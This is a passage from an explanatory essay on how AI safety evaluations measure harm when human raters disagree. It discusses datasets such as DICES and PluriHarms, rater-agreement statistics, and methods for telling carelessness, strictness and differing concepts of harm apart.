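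V-Dem applies the model to narrow questions rather than to democracy as a whole. One such question is freedom from political killings, and experts are very unlikely to disagree that more killings mean less of it. An AI evaluator could likewise fit the model to ratings of how strongly an answer encourages sudden stopping, where raters differ mainly in strictness and care. The model is much less suited to ratings of whether a refusal harmed the woman, because raters may disagree about which direction on the scale means more harm.

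## The case for reporting the disagreement instead of removing it

An evaluator may ask 100 people how much harm was done by refusing to answer the woman's question and find that half see almost none and half see a great deal. She could train them to apply one definition, but then half would be recording a view they reject. Supporters of reporting the disagreement think the split is the most useful thing she has learned. If people differ for good reasons, a developer or regulator needs to know how many object, how strongly, and who they are.

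Machine-learning researchers have usually treated disagreement between labelers as a sign of bad data and settled it by majority vote. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines this practice in HateXplain, a collection of social media posts each labeled by three people. It argues that majority voting presents a value judgment as a fact, and that models trained on the results become overconfident about the posts people disagree on. The evidence comes from one dataset, and the paper only hypothesizes that its findings extend to AI safety benchmarks.

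### Two answers that average 50

Suppose 100 people rate two answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Everyone gives the first answer 50. Half give the second answer 10, and the other half give it 90. Both answers average 50, although nobody thinks the second one is moderately harmful. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) similarly warns that averaging psychiatrists' ratings of chatbot answers can produce a midpoint that matches no psychiatrist's judgment.

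Adding a margin of error doesn't reveal the split. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the ratings (roughly, their typical distance from the average) divided by the square root of the number of raters. For the second answer it is 40/√100, or 4, so a 95 percent interval runs from about 42 to 58, but no rater gave a score in that range. If 10,000 people split the same way, the interval would shrink to about 49 to 51, even though they would be just as divided.

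V-Dem's 68 percent intervals have the same limitation because they describe uncertainty about one underlying value. A wide interval may mean only that few experts rated the country.

Several statistics describe the spread itself. Entropy measures how evenly the ratings are distributed among the possible answers:

H = −Σ p ln(p)

Here p is the share of raters who gave a particular answer, and the sum runs over every answer given. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees. The table compares entropy with two other measures for four sets of ratings, each of which averages 50.

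| Ratings from 100 people | Standard deviation | Entropy | Share giving 60 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Half say 49, half say 51 | 1 | 0.69 | 0% |
| Half say 10, half say 90 | 40 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 32 say 0, 36 say 50, 32 say 100 | 40 | 1.10 | 32% |

Entropy ignores the distance between ratings, so it is the same whether they differ by two points or by 80. The standard deviation separates those two cases but is identical for the last two answers, even though only one of them has a large group in the middle. The share of people who find an answer harmful is the easiest figure to explain, but it depends on the cutoff. If 50 counted as harmful, the first answer would go from no objectors to 100.

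The safest choice is therefore to publish the full distribution, which takes only a small bar chart for one answer. A benchmark with 12,000 answers would also need summary statistics, at least to identify which charts are worth looking at.

### What V-Dem lets its users see

V-Dem publishes each expert's ratings alongside its scores, in a coder-level dataset that Coppedge and colleagues describe. It also releases the full range of values that its model estimates for each score. Users can inspect the ratings or analyze them in their own way.

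Someone who doubts a country's V-Dem score can check the coder-level file to see whether its five experts agreed or split into two camps. They can also take a simple average of the ratings or fit a model with different assumptions. The file matters most for dissenters, because it keeps their ratings unadjusted, while V-Dem's own model reduces the influence of experts who consistently diverge from the rest. Experts also work separately, so the file records what each one thought before hearing from the others.

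When one expert rates a country 2 and another rates it 3, they may hold the same view of the country but apply different thresholds. Five experts are also too few to show how expert opinion is distributed, since a three-to-two split could easily have gone the other way with different recruits.

The release also includes little information about which experts gave which ratings. V-Dem removes names and other identifying details because some governments might punish the people who rate them and others might try to influence the ratings. Its researchers have privately checked whether experts' characteristics predict their ratings, using a questionnaire that covers sex, age, education and views about democracy. Only country of origin predicted ratings consistently. Experts from the country being rated gave harsher ratings.

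### 104 people on the same conversations

The early landmark for AI safety is DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety). Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) explain in *DICES Dataset* that most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation. For the main part of DICES, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers from four racial or ethnic groups and three age groups. For a second part, 60 to 70 people from the United States and India rated each of 990 conversations.

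In all of these conversations, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. Raters of the 350 conversations judged the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe", so an objection to a product endorsement counted as much as an objection to dangerous instructions. After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, 36,400 verdicts remained. Just over 60 percent were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure".

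In-house safety experts had labeled the same conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34 percent of them. The experts called 30 percent of the conversations unsafe when the crowd called them safe, and did the reverse for 4 percent. These experts write rating guidelines, so they may have noticed violations that the crowd missed, or they may simply have a stricter idea of safety.

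*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes an exchange in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. A majority vote would record only "unsafe". But 70 percent of Black raters called the reply unsafe, compared with 36 percent of White raters, so an all-White panel would probably have passed it.

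A single striking example could be luck. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, therefore compared how much the members of a group agree with one another and how much they agree with everyone else:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement with people outside it

An index above 1 suggests that the group has a shared outlook of its own. Both agreement figures are corrected for chance in the manner of Krippendorff's alpha. To see whether an index could have arisen by accident, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic labels among the raters and recalculated it. These are some of the results for the 350 conversations:

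| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| All Latino raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.139 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

Neither age nor gender mattered on its own, but some combinations of race and gender did. White men agreed with one another largely because they chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women agreed with people outside their group more than with each other, so an average of their answers would suggest a shared view they don't have.

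These results need further testing before they can be treated as facts about Americans. Some groups had only nine members, and of the five indices in the table, only the one for White men remained significant after a correction for testing many groups at once. Homan and colleagues used a different statistical method to analyze responses from 252 raters across both parts of DICES, and also found that race and gender had combined effects.

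Which groups matter also depends on the task. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the same index to D3, a collection of social media posts that 4,309 people from 21 countries had rated for offensiveness. They found a significant shared outlook within most world regions, and age mattered too.

Later datasets widened the range of people and material. PRISM (2024), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, recorded how 1,500 people from many countries rated their own conversations with chatbots, and DIVE (2025), by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, covered generated images. *Pluralis v0.1* had only four local raters for each of three language groups in India, too few to show how much Tamil speakers, for example, differ among themselves.

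### Which requests divide people

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) set out to find cases that people would disagree about, which DICES did not specifically do. It started with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and used a language model to write 11 versions of each, from completely benign (level 0) to unambiguously harmful (level 1). An algorithm then picked 150 prompts on varied topics, weighted heavily toward borderline ones. The target mix was 64 percent from levels 0.4 to 0.6 and 2 percent from the two extremes.

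One hundred Americans each rated all 150 prompts, which produced 15,000 ratings. The scale ran from 0, with the example of asking about today's weather in Seattle, to 100, with the example of asking how to traffic children across borders. Raters used their own values to score prompts between those two. They also answered questions about their backgrounds, moral views, empathy and familiarity with AI.

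Ratings tended to rise with the intended level of harm (rank correlation 0.59). Raters disagreed most between levels 0.4 and 0.8, where the ratings had higher variance and entropy. Either a nurse or someone in danger could have sent one of the most divisive prompts, a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm.

Li and colleagues then modeled the ratings using features of the prompts, such as the harmful actions they involved and the values at stake. These features accounted for 27.3% of the variation in ratings (R² = 0.273). Prompts that involved child harm, self-harm or crime got higher ratings, while those that involved psychological or social harm got lower ones.

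The raters' traits explained far less of the variation, with an R² of 0.023. People who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more often gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. R² rose to 0.069 when the model included interactions between traits. For instance, political differences were larger among people with more experience of online abuse.

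Li and colleagues argue that the effect of traits is small but systematic, and that their design limited it because most of the variation came from the prompts. That is fair, but even a model with both prompt features and rater traits reached only 0.307. The unexplained part must include opinions the questionnaires didn't capture, different uses of the 100-point scale, and inconsistency. It is therefore harder to tell who holds which view than a chart of group averages would suggest.

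Language models predicted a person's ratings more accurately from that person's other ratings than from the group's averages. Li and colleagues gave the models one person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked them to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. GPT-4.1's predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when it received the group's average ratings instead. GPT-5's errors were about the same, at 19.5 and 25.6 points. Random guesses were off by 38.6 points.

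The gain of about six points may not all come from knowing people's values. A model can improve its predictions by adjusting for someone's habit of always giving high numbers, without learning anything about what that person considers harmful. When GPT-4.1 received a written summary of a person's values instead of their ratings, its predictions were off by 23.3 points, which is consistent with this explanation. Li and colleagues instead conclude that such summaries don't capture everything behind a judgment.

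PluriHarms favors borderline prompts, so it can't show how often people disagree about ordinary requests. A developer who quoted the spread of its ratings as typical would greatly exaggerate the conflict. The study also asked people to imagine that the chatbot had given a helpful and accurate answer. This makes the ratings independent of any particular model, but it left people no way to record the view that refusing a request does harm.

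### Scores under several named definitions

A spread shows that people differ without showing what they differ about. An evaluator could learn more by asking raters to apply each of several definitions in turn and publishing a score for each. With invented figures, the results for two of the antidepressant answers might look like this:

| Definition of harm | Call the refusal harmful | Call the explanation harmful |
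|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | 2% | 30% |
| Bad expected consequences | 55% | 25% |
| Disrespect for her choice | 85% | 5% |
| Failure to help | 95% | 3% |

Most of the disagreement about the refusal now appears as differences between the rows, and the disagreement left within each row has a narrower cause. The 30 percent in the first row probably arises because the policy doesn't say whether explaining withdrawal counts as medical advice, an omission its author could fix. The near-even split in the second row is about what women in this position would do, which a trial could help settle.

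DICES already allows a version of this by including separate verdicts for harmful content, unfair bias and policy violations. Users can ignore the verdicts on policy violations if they consider those a company's private concern. As with components, the evaluator still chooses which verdicts to list.

### A divided result and a decision

A developer must eventually release a model or hold it back, and a distribution of opinions doesn't determine which. Somebody has to choose a rule, and reasonable rules conflict. If a release depended on the reply about the lynching tree, which 59 percent of raters objected to, a simple majority rule would block it. So would a rule that blocked a release whenever a majority of any group objected. A rule that required two thirds of all raters to object would allow it.

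Averaging harm ratings lets one person's 10 cancel another's 90, a rule few people would defend if they saw it written down. Publishing the full distribution lets a developer adopt a rule that an average can't support, such as holding back any model with answers that a fifth of raters score above 80. A regulator can then apply a stricter rule to the same ratings without running a new test.

The rule that protects every group is appealing but hard to apply to small groups. Suppose each rater has a 30 percent chance of calling an answer unsafe, whatever their group. In a group of ten, the chance that at least half object is 15 percent. With 13 separate groups of ten, the chance that this happens in at least one is 88 percent, so the rule would block most such answers through luck. Larger groups reduce the problem, as do statistical models like the one Homan and colleagues used, which pull estimates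 for small groups towards the overall average.

Some decisions don't have to be the same for everyone. A developer could let users choose how blunt or cautious their chatbot is, and the PluriHarms predictions suggest that a model could learn a person's preferences from examples. Personal settings work for crude jokes and perhaps for frank talk about medication, but not for weapons instructions, because the people at risk don't choose the setting.

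### What group averages leave out

Reporting scores by group can lead readers to treat a group as if it had one opinion. The DICES raters disagreed even within groups. The highest agreement within any group in the table, after correcting for chance, is only 0.238. Black raters were more likely to object to the lynching exchange, but 30 percent of them did not call it unsafe. Li and colleagues warn that people could misuse findings like theirs to profile or stereotype individuals.

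Groups also don't always differ. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments of what someone should do in everyday scenarios, with ten raters for each scenario. Raters of different nationalities, ages and genders chose the action that displayed a given trait at similar rates. Most of the raters lived in the United States or Britain, so the result doesn't rule out wider cultural differences. But it is a reason to test for group differences before reporting them.

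Leaving groups out can also hide failures that a test on the whole pool of raters doesn't detect. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether a language model that judges answers preserves what human raters have in common. Four models passed on the 350 DICES conversations when the test used the whole pool. When the test required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma-3-12B passed. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latino raters.

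A sensible compromise is to report each group's average alongside the spread within the group and the number of raters. An evaluator can also group people by how they rate, as Polis does with votes, and then check whether the groups differ in age or race. This avoids assuming that people disagree along demographic lines.

### Careless ratings that look like opinions

Reporting the spread of ratings can make careless ratings look like real disagreement. Suppose 80 of 100 raters read an answer properly and score its harmfulness at 10 out of 100, while the other 20 pick numbers at random. About eight of those 20 will give it 60 or more. A chart of the results would suggest that 8 percent of people find the answer harmful, even though nobody who read it properly does. The problem is worse with small panels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* acknowledges that, with three raters per post,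 a two-to-one split may only mean that one rater misread the post.

The best replies use evidence other than the disputed ratings. Li and colleagues hid three instructions among their prompts, each telling raters to give a score within a certain range, and excluded the eight people who failed any. They also included three plainly harmful prompts, which averaged 92, and three plainly benign ones, which averaged 7. Those averages would be unlikely if many raters had been guessing. Both checks help detect careless raters, but someone with unusual values can pass them.

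Homan and colleagues used a riskier method. They looked for people who worked suspiciously fast, kept giving the same answer, or disagreed with the others unusually often, and inspected each case by hand before removing anyone. Treating frequent disagreement as a warning sign still puts sincere dissenters under suspicion, which is awkward in a project meant to preserve their views. V-Dem, by contrast, begins with a strong presumption that an expert's ratings are plausible, and has removed fewer than a dozen of its more than 5,000 experts.

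Misunderstood instructions are harder to detect, because a rater can misread the instructions and still apply them attentively and consistently. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) looks for these misunderstandings by building a simple model of each rater. A program marks which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text, and the model learns which concepts lead that rater to answer "unsafe". These models predicted the verdicts of language-model raters with more than 80 percent accuracy.

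Comparing these models can show that one rater reacts to what the user wrote while another reacts only to the chatbot's reply. If the instructions said to judge the reply, the first rater has made a mistake, even if a sincere one. Oesterling and colleagues found systematic differences between demographic groups in DICES, but they also found that raters had misread the instructions in various ways, so some of the apparent diversity in the dataset was confusion about the task.

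Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere differences from errors. They released the ratings of all 123 people, including the 19 they flagged, so anyone who suspects the cleaning removed a viewpoint can restore their ratings and see what changes.

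## Whether disagreement is error, a different use of the scale or a different concept

Two people might give the same answer different harmfulness scores because one of them was careless, because they see the same amount of harm but reserve high scores for different levels of harm, or because they mean different things by harm. The four positions on measurement differ largely in which of these causes they expect. Evaluators who fix a definition expect mostly error, which training can reduce. Those who model the raters also expect some raters to be stricter than others. Those who publish the disagreement expect raters to have different concepts of harm, and those who score components hope that narrower questions will leave less room for those different concepts.

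### What each cause leaves in the ratings

Suppose four people score five answers to the antidepressant question from 0 (harmless) to 10 (very harmful). These numbers are invented.

| Answer | Typical rater | Careless rater | Strict rater | Rater who counts failure to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urges her to stop overnight | 8 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Gives a fast schedule for cutting the dose | 6 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
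| Explains the risks | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Refers her to the prescriber | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Refuses to discuss it | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Rank correlation with the typical rater | – | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A careless rater scores some responses too high and others too low, and would make different mistakes next month. Averaging over more raters reduces this kind of error. If each person's score is typically off by 2 points at random, the average of 25 people's scores is typically off by 2/√25, or 0.4 points.

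If a strict rater adds 2 points to every answer's harm score, hiring more equally strict raters won't remove the 2 points, but the ranking of the answers stays the same. Comparisons between chatbots also remain valid, as long as the same people rate both.

The rater who counts failure to help as harm has the same average score as the typical rater, so comparing averages would not reveal that this rater ranks the refusal second from the top instead of last. A bigger panel makes the panel's average more stable, but the ranking still depends on whom the evaluator recruited. With these scores, the refusal overtakes the fast schedule once more than five eighths of the panel counts failure to help as harm.

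Some mistakes also change how raters rank cases, because people can misread instructions in the same way every time. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examines 91 conversations on which most human raters disagreed with most language models, although both had the same written definitions. Some of the people had assumed that a conversation could belong to only one category of harm and, without working through the definition, had flagged death threats with no identifiable target. These raters were wrong by the rules they had agreed to apply, but their ratings would look just like those of people with a different concept.

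### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether expertise and preparation remove disagreement by having three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to judge how chatbots answer people in distress. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each produced 90 responses.

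The psychiatrists scored every response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, with a written description of each score. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and comparing practice ratings. They then worked alone, without knowing which model had written each response.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha | Average from A | Average from B | Average from C |
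|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
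| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

An intraclass correlation below 0.40 is commonly considered poor, and every factor scored well below that. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the correlations, but only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

Some of the widest gaps between the psychiatrists' scores were on responses about suicide and self-harm. On responses about suicidal thoughts, a psychiatrist's score was typically 0.60 points from the average of the three, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. Disagreement was slightly greater on responses about hallucinations, but the six responses with the most disagreement all concerned suicide or self-harm.

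Afterwards the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for about an hour and found three outlooks. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and passed most responses that could not. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, counted a safe but cold response as a failure, and said that there is no objective test for a good response. Psychiatrist C worried that a response suited to one culture could be wrong for another, and that the chatbot had no information about the user's circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. They argue that more discussion might only have taught the psychiatrists to conform.

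### How much three raters can show

The interviews support this conclusion better than the statistics do. Alpha can fall below zero when psychiatrists rank the responses in opposite ways, which is how Jafari and colleagues interpret the −0.203 for boundaries, but also when one psychiatrist is consistently stricter than another. Suppose one psychiatrist gives half the responses a 5 and half a 4, and another scores each response 2 points lower. They rank the responses identically, yet alpha is about −0.6.

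Psychiatrist C gave 92 percent of all responses a 2 for boundaries. The researchers stress that C gave a 2 in 96 percent of the cases where A gave a 4, but that is hardly more than C's usual rate. The intraclass correlation for boundaries was slightly above zero even though it also counts differences in strictness as disagreement, so on balance the psychiatrists' rankings had a little in common.

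C's reason for these low scores could fit either explanation. C gave high marks only when the chatbot said outright that it was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if it didn't pose as a therapist and suggested professional help. C may have set a higher standard for the same quality. To find out, the researchers could have shown both psychiatrists one response that said it came from an AI but didn't suggest professional help, and another that suggested professional help but didn't mention being an AI. If the psychiatrists had ranked the two in opposite orders, that would have shown that they had different concepts of a good boundary.

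The correlation between each psychiatrist's scores for empathy and boundaries is better evidence. It was 0.90 for B, which suggests that B was rating both on one overall impression, and 0.40 for A. Uniform strictness doesn't explain this gap, because adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation. C's correlation was 0.05, but this is weak evidence because C's boundary scores barely varied.

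The average harm scores also rule out the possibility that each person was equally strict about everything. Jafari and colleagues took C's high scores on the two harm factors to mean that C saw the most danger, but their rubric defines a 5 as no foreseeable harm. By that definition, C was the most lenient of the three about harm and the strictest about boundaries and empathy.

Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the ratings don't show how much of the disagreement was random. Most responses scored well on harm, and this low variation probably also reduced the intraclass correlations, which fall when the responses differ little, even if raters are seldom far apart. The interviews came after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have given more coherent reasons for their scores than they had at the time.

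Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, which is about right. They had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so the effect of the outlook can't be separated from that of the individual, and they had picked psychiatrists with varied specialties and orientations. The study shows that a rubric and a calibration session don't guarantee agreement among experts, but not how common such disagreement is. Other safety raters have agreed much more closely. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), people with backgrounds in AI safety followed written guidelines and reached average kappas of 0.85 and 0.74 on two kinds of safety in models that handle both text and images. Their kappa fell to 0.63 for malicious image edits, where the harmful intent was sometimes hard to infer from the edited image alone.

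### The same ranking with different verdicts

In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) found a case where differences in strictness explain more of the disagreement. They and other people with disabilities identified 12 kinds of harm that chatbots can do to disabled users, such as dangerous physical advice, stereotyping and pity. In one prompt, a user asks how a blind person can cook an egg. If the chatbot suggests touching the hot pan, an ordinary toxicity filter would miss the harm.

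Four raters, whose experience included disability, scored 175 prompts for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Some were much stricter than others, with median scores ranging from 2 to 4, but they ranked the 12 categories almost identically (rank correlation 0.99).

The agreement looked much weaker when pairs of raters labeled 525 chatbot responses as harmful or safe. They disagreed on 143 responses (27 percent), and the average kappa was only 0.31. The two results are compatible because each category's score averages at least ten prompts, so random errors mostly cancel out, as do many disagreements about the order of individual prompts, whereas the label for a single response isn't averaged in this way.

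When the only labels are "harmful" and "safe", raters can also disagree just because one is stricter than the other. Suppose two raters rank 100 responses in the same order, but one calls the worst 40 harmful and the other only the worst 10. They agree on 70 responses and would be expected to agree on 58 by chance, so kappa is 0.12/0.42, or 0.29. That is almost the figure in *DisaBench*, even though these two raters share the same concept of harm and make no mistakes.

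Kim and colleagues nevertheless think that the raters' concepts differed. Agreement was highest on physical harm and stereotyping, and lowest on pity (kappa 0.09) and erasure (0.18), which means ignoring a disability where it matters. All the raters used the same rubric, so Kim and colleagues doubt that vague guidelines caused the disagreement, and they point out that disabled people disagree among themselves about pity. Their explanation is plausible, but only 33 responses concerned pity and 30 erasure. If most of those were borderline cases, raters who differed only in strictness would also have disagreed about them.

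A graded scale makes differences in strictness easier to recognize. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that when its raters disagreed about harm, they were usually one step apart, most often between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and almost never chose opposite ends of the scale. Different thresholds would produce this pattern, but small random errors would produce a similar one. If the difference is one of thresholds, the same people should always give the higher ratings.

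### Asking the same person twice

The most direct test for random error is to have people rate the same item again without reminding them of their first score. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) included this test in a study of the similarity between paired chatbot responses. Raters saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order. On a five-point scale, they repeated their first score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the question. An evaluator shouldn't normally expect two raters to agree more often than one rater agrees with her own earlier scores.

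*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) had raters score how subjective various texts were, and on one set of 250 texts they showed almost no agreement. When two of the raters scored that set again, their new scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, higher than either rater's correlation with their own earlier scores (0.58 and 0.42). Both had changed their scores most on the texts they had disagreed about most. Their original disagreement therefore did not come from a settled difference in concept.

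In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched existing data for cases where someone had happened to rate the same reply more than once. One participant in the PRISM dataset had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers think people often have no opinion about such a bland exchange but give a number because the task requires one.

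PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so it compares ratings of three pairs of prompts that mean nearly the same thing. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One participant gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. Three pairs is a small sample, though, and whether two prompts are equivalent is partly a matter of opinion.

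The less consistent half of the PluriHarms participants gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing very inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the lower ratings as a bias towards leniency. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent participants could therefore exclude lenient people along with careless ones.

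Repeat ratings also can't detect when raters are using different concepts, because each rater can apply their own concept consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

### Comparing a rater's scores with a reference

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) introduces two measures that separate how people use a scale from how well their ratings track harm. Each measure compares the ratings of a person or group with reference labels that mark every item safe or unsafe. These labels can come from trained raters who follow guidelines or from the rest of the crowd.

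One measure tests ordering by checking whether the share of items labeled unsafe in the reference rises with the rater's score. Suppose the reference labels are unsafe for 20 percent of the items a rater scores 1, 50 percent of the 2s and 80 percent of the 3s. Each higher score then indicates a greater chance that an item is labeled unsafe. If the figure is 50 percent for all three scores, knowing whether the rater gave an item a 1 or a 3 doesn't help predict its reference label.

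The other measure tests discrimination, or whether unsafe items get higher scores than safe ones:

discrimination = sum over all scores s of P(score below s, if safe) × P(score of s, if unsafe)

This equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. A rater can do well on this measure while using the middle of the scale haphazardly. A rater who does well on both measures has a concept of harm close to the reference's. Doing badly on both could mean that the rater has a different concept or is guessing.

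Mishra and colleagues used these measures on ratings of AI-generated images from 30 groups defined by ethnicity, age and gender. With trained raters as the reference, Latino and East Asian groups scored lowest on ordering but told safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other groups. This pattern is consistent with a different use of the scale or different views about fine gradations of harm.

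Groups of Black raters scored lowest on both measures when the rest of the crowd was the reference. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because careless raters should do badly against any reference, and these groups did not score lowest against the trained raters. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines covered harms to marginalized groups that the crowd as a whole noticed less.

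Mishra and colleagues ran the same analysis on 107,620 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The discrimination figures from an item response model correlated strongly with their own measure of discrimination (above 0.7) but hardly at all with ordering (below 0.1). An evaluator who checked only the item response model could therefore miss people whose middle scores mean something different. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their new measures can show that groups differ but not why.

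### Letting a model sort the raters

Researchers can also look for different concepts with a statistical model that allows raters to form groups with separate scales. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) did this in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, using 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration. Ten people with little training labeled every comment as racist or not. The strictest flagged 1,575 comments and the most lenient 379. They unanimously labeled 24 percent of the comments not racist and 5 percent racist.

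The model gives each comment a separate severity score for each group of raters:

P(rater says "racist") = F(λ × θ − γ)

Here θ is the comment's severity on the scale of that rater's group, λ is how closely the rater's verdicts follow that scale, γ is the rater's threshold, and F is the cumulative normal distribution, as in V-Dem's model. The model estimates the number of groups from the data and places each rater in exactly one group.

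It found two groups, of six and four people. The correlation between their severity scales was 0.60, so they agreed about most comments but ranked many differently. The disputed comments were more often political opinions, while both groups usually recognized crude insults and stereotypes as racist.

Strictness also varied greatly within each group. Under the fitted model, if a comment had average severity on the larger group's scale, one member of that group would call it racist 2 percent of the time and another 54 percent of the time. A model with only one scale would have had to treat the differences between the groups as noise, and a report of raw disagreement would not have separated them from these differences in strictness.

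The evidence for exactly two concepts is weaker. Cucco and colleagues report that related scales fit much better than unrelated ones, but they don't report how well a single scale fits. Ten people is a small number to sort into groups, and they all had similar backgrounds. The model also assumes every verdict is sincere, so four people who had misread the task in the same way could have appeared as a group with its own perspective.

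### Asking raters for their reasons

The obvious way to find out what groups mean by their scores is to ask them. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 5,372 written comments from a study in which 637 people rated AI-generated images for harm. The task offered categories such as violent, sexual or stereotyped, but raters also considered other things. Some judged the intention behind the prompt, although the instructions told them to prioritize the image. Others found a badly drawn face disturbing, and one thought the distortion meant the person was in pain.

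One image showed a man covered in red paint. Most of the people who gave a reason chose "violent". Some comments mentioned blood, while others pointed out that the description said it was paint. These raters may have had the same concept of violence and disagreed only about what they were looking at, which we could not have learned from their scores alone.

Wang and colleagues also asked people to rate how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. On a scale from 0 to 4, White raters averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, while Black raters averaged 1.09 and 1.23. The gap between the two groups is about twice as large when people rate for themselves. If a survey asks only "How harmful is this?", some raters may give their own view while others estimate the public's.

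A third of the raters wrote no comments, so the comments don't represent all raters equally. People are also often wrong about why they made a decision, as Oesterling and colleagues point out. They model individual raters to predict which features of a text led to an "unsafe" verdict, and suggest that an evaluator remove those features and see whether the verdict changes. When they tried this with language models as the raters, the verdict after editing matched the prediction in more than half the cases. Sometimes, however, the editing program only added a disclaimer and left the dangerous content in place.

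The same method found raters in DICES who marked replies unsafe because the chatbot had changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, though the safety experts had labeled such replies safe. The instructions didn't say whether changing the subject was enough, so Oesterling and colleagues attribute this disagreement to an ambiguous policy. But they treat a similar case as a difference in values between age groups. A user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot later responded warmly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues concede that ambiguity is hard to separate from differences in values, because whoever clarifies the policy has to decide whether a chatbot ought to correct people.

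### When strictness and a different concept look the same

None of these methods can distinguish a strict rater from one with a different concept of harm when there are too few shared cases. Suppose most people would rank four answers to the antidepressant question from most to least harmful in the order below, but would call only the first one harmful.

| Answer | Typical rater | Strict rater | Rater who counts failure to help |
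|---|---|---|---|
| Urges her to stop overnight | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| Gives a fast schedule for cutting the dose | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless |
| Refuses to discuss it | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |
| Explains the risks | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |

If the test leaves out the fast schedule, the last two raters give identical verdicts. Repeating the test or having 1,000 people judge the other three answers wouldn't distinguish these two raters. A model that assumes a single trait would classify both as strict and correct their scores in the same way. That correction would be right for one but would erase the other's view.

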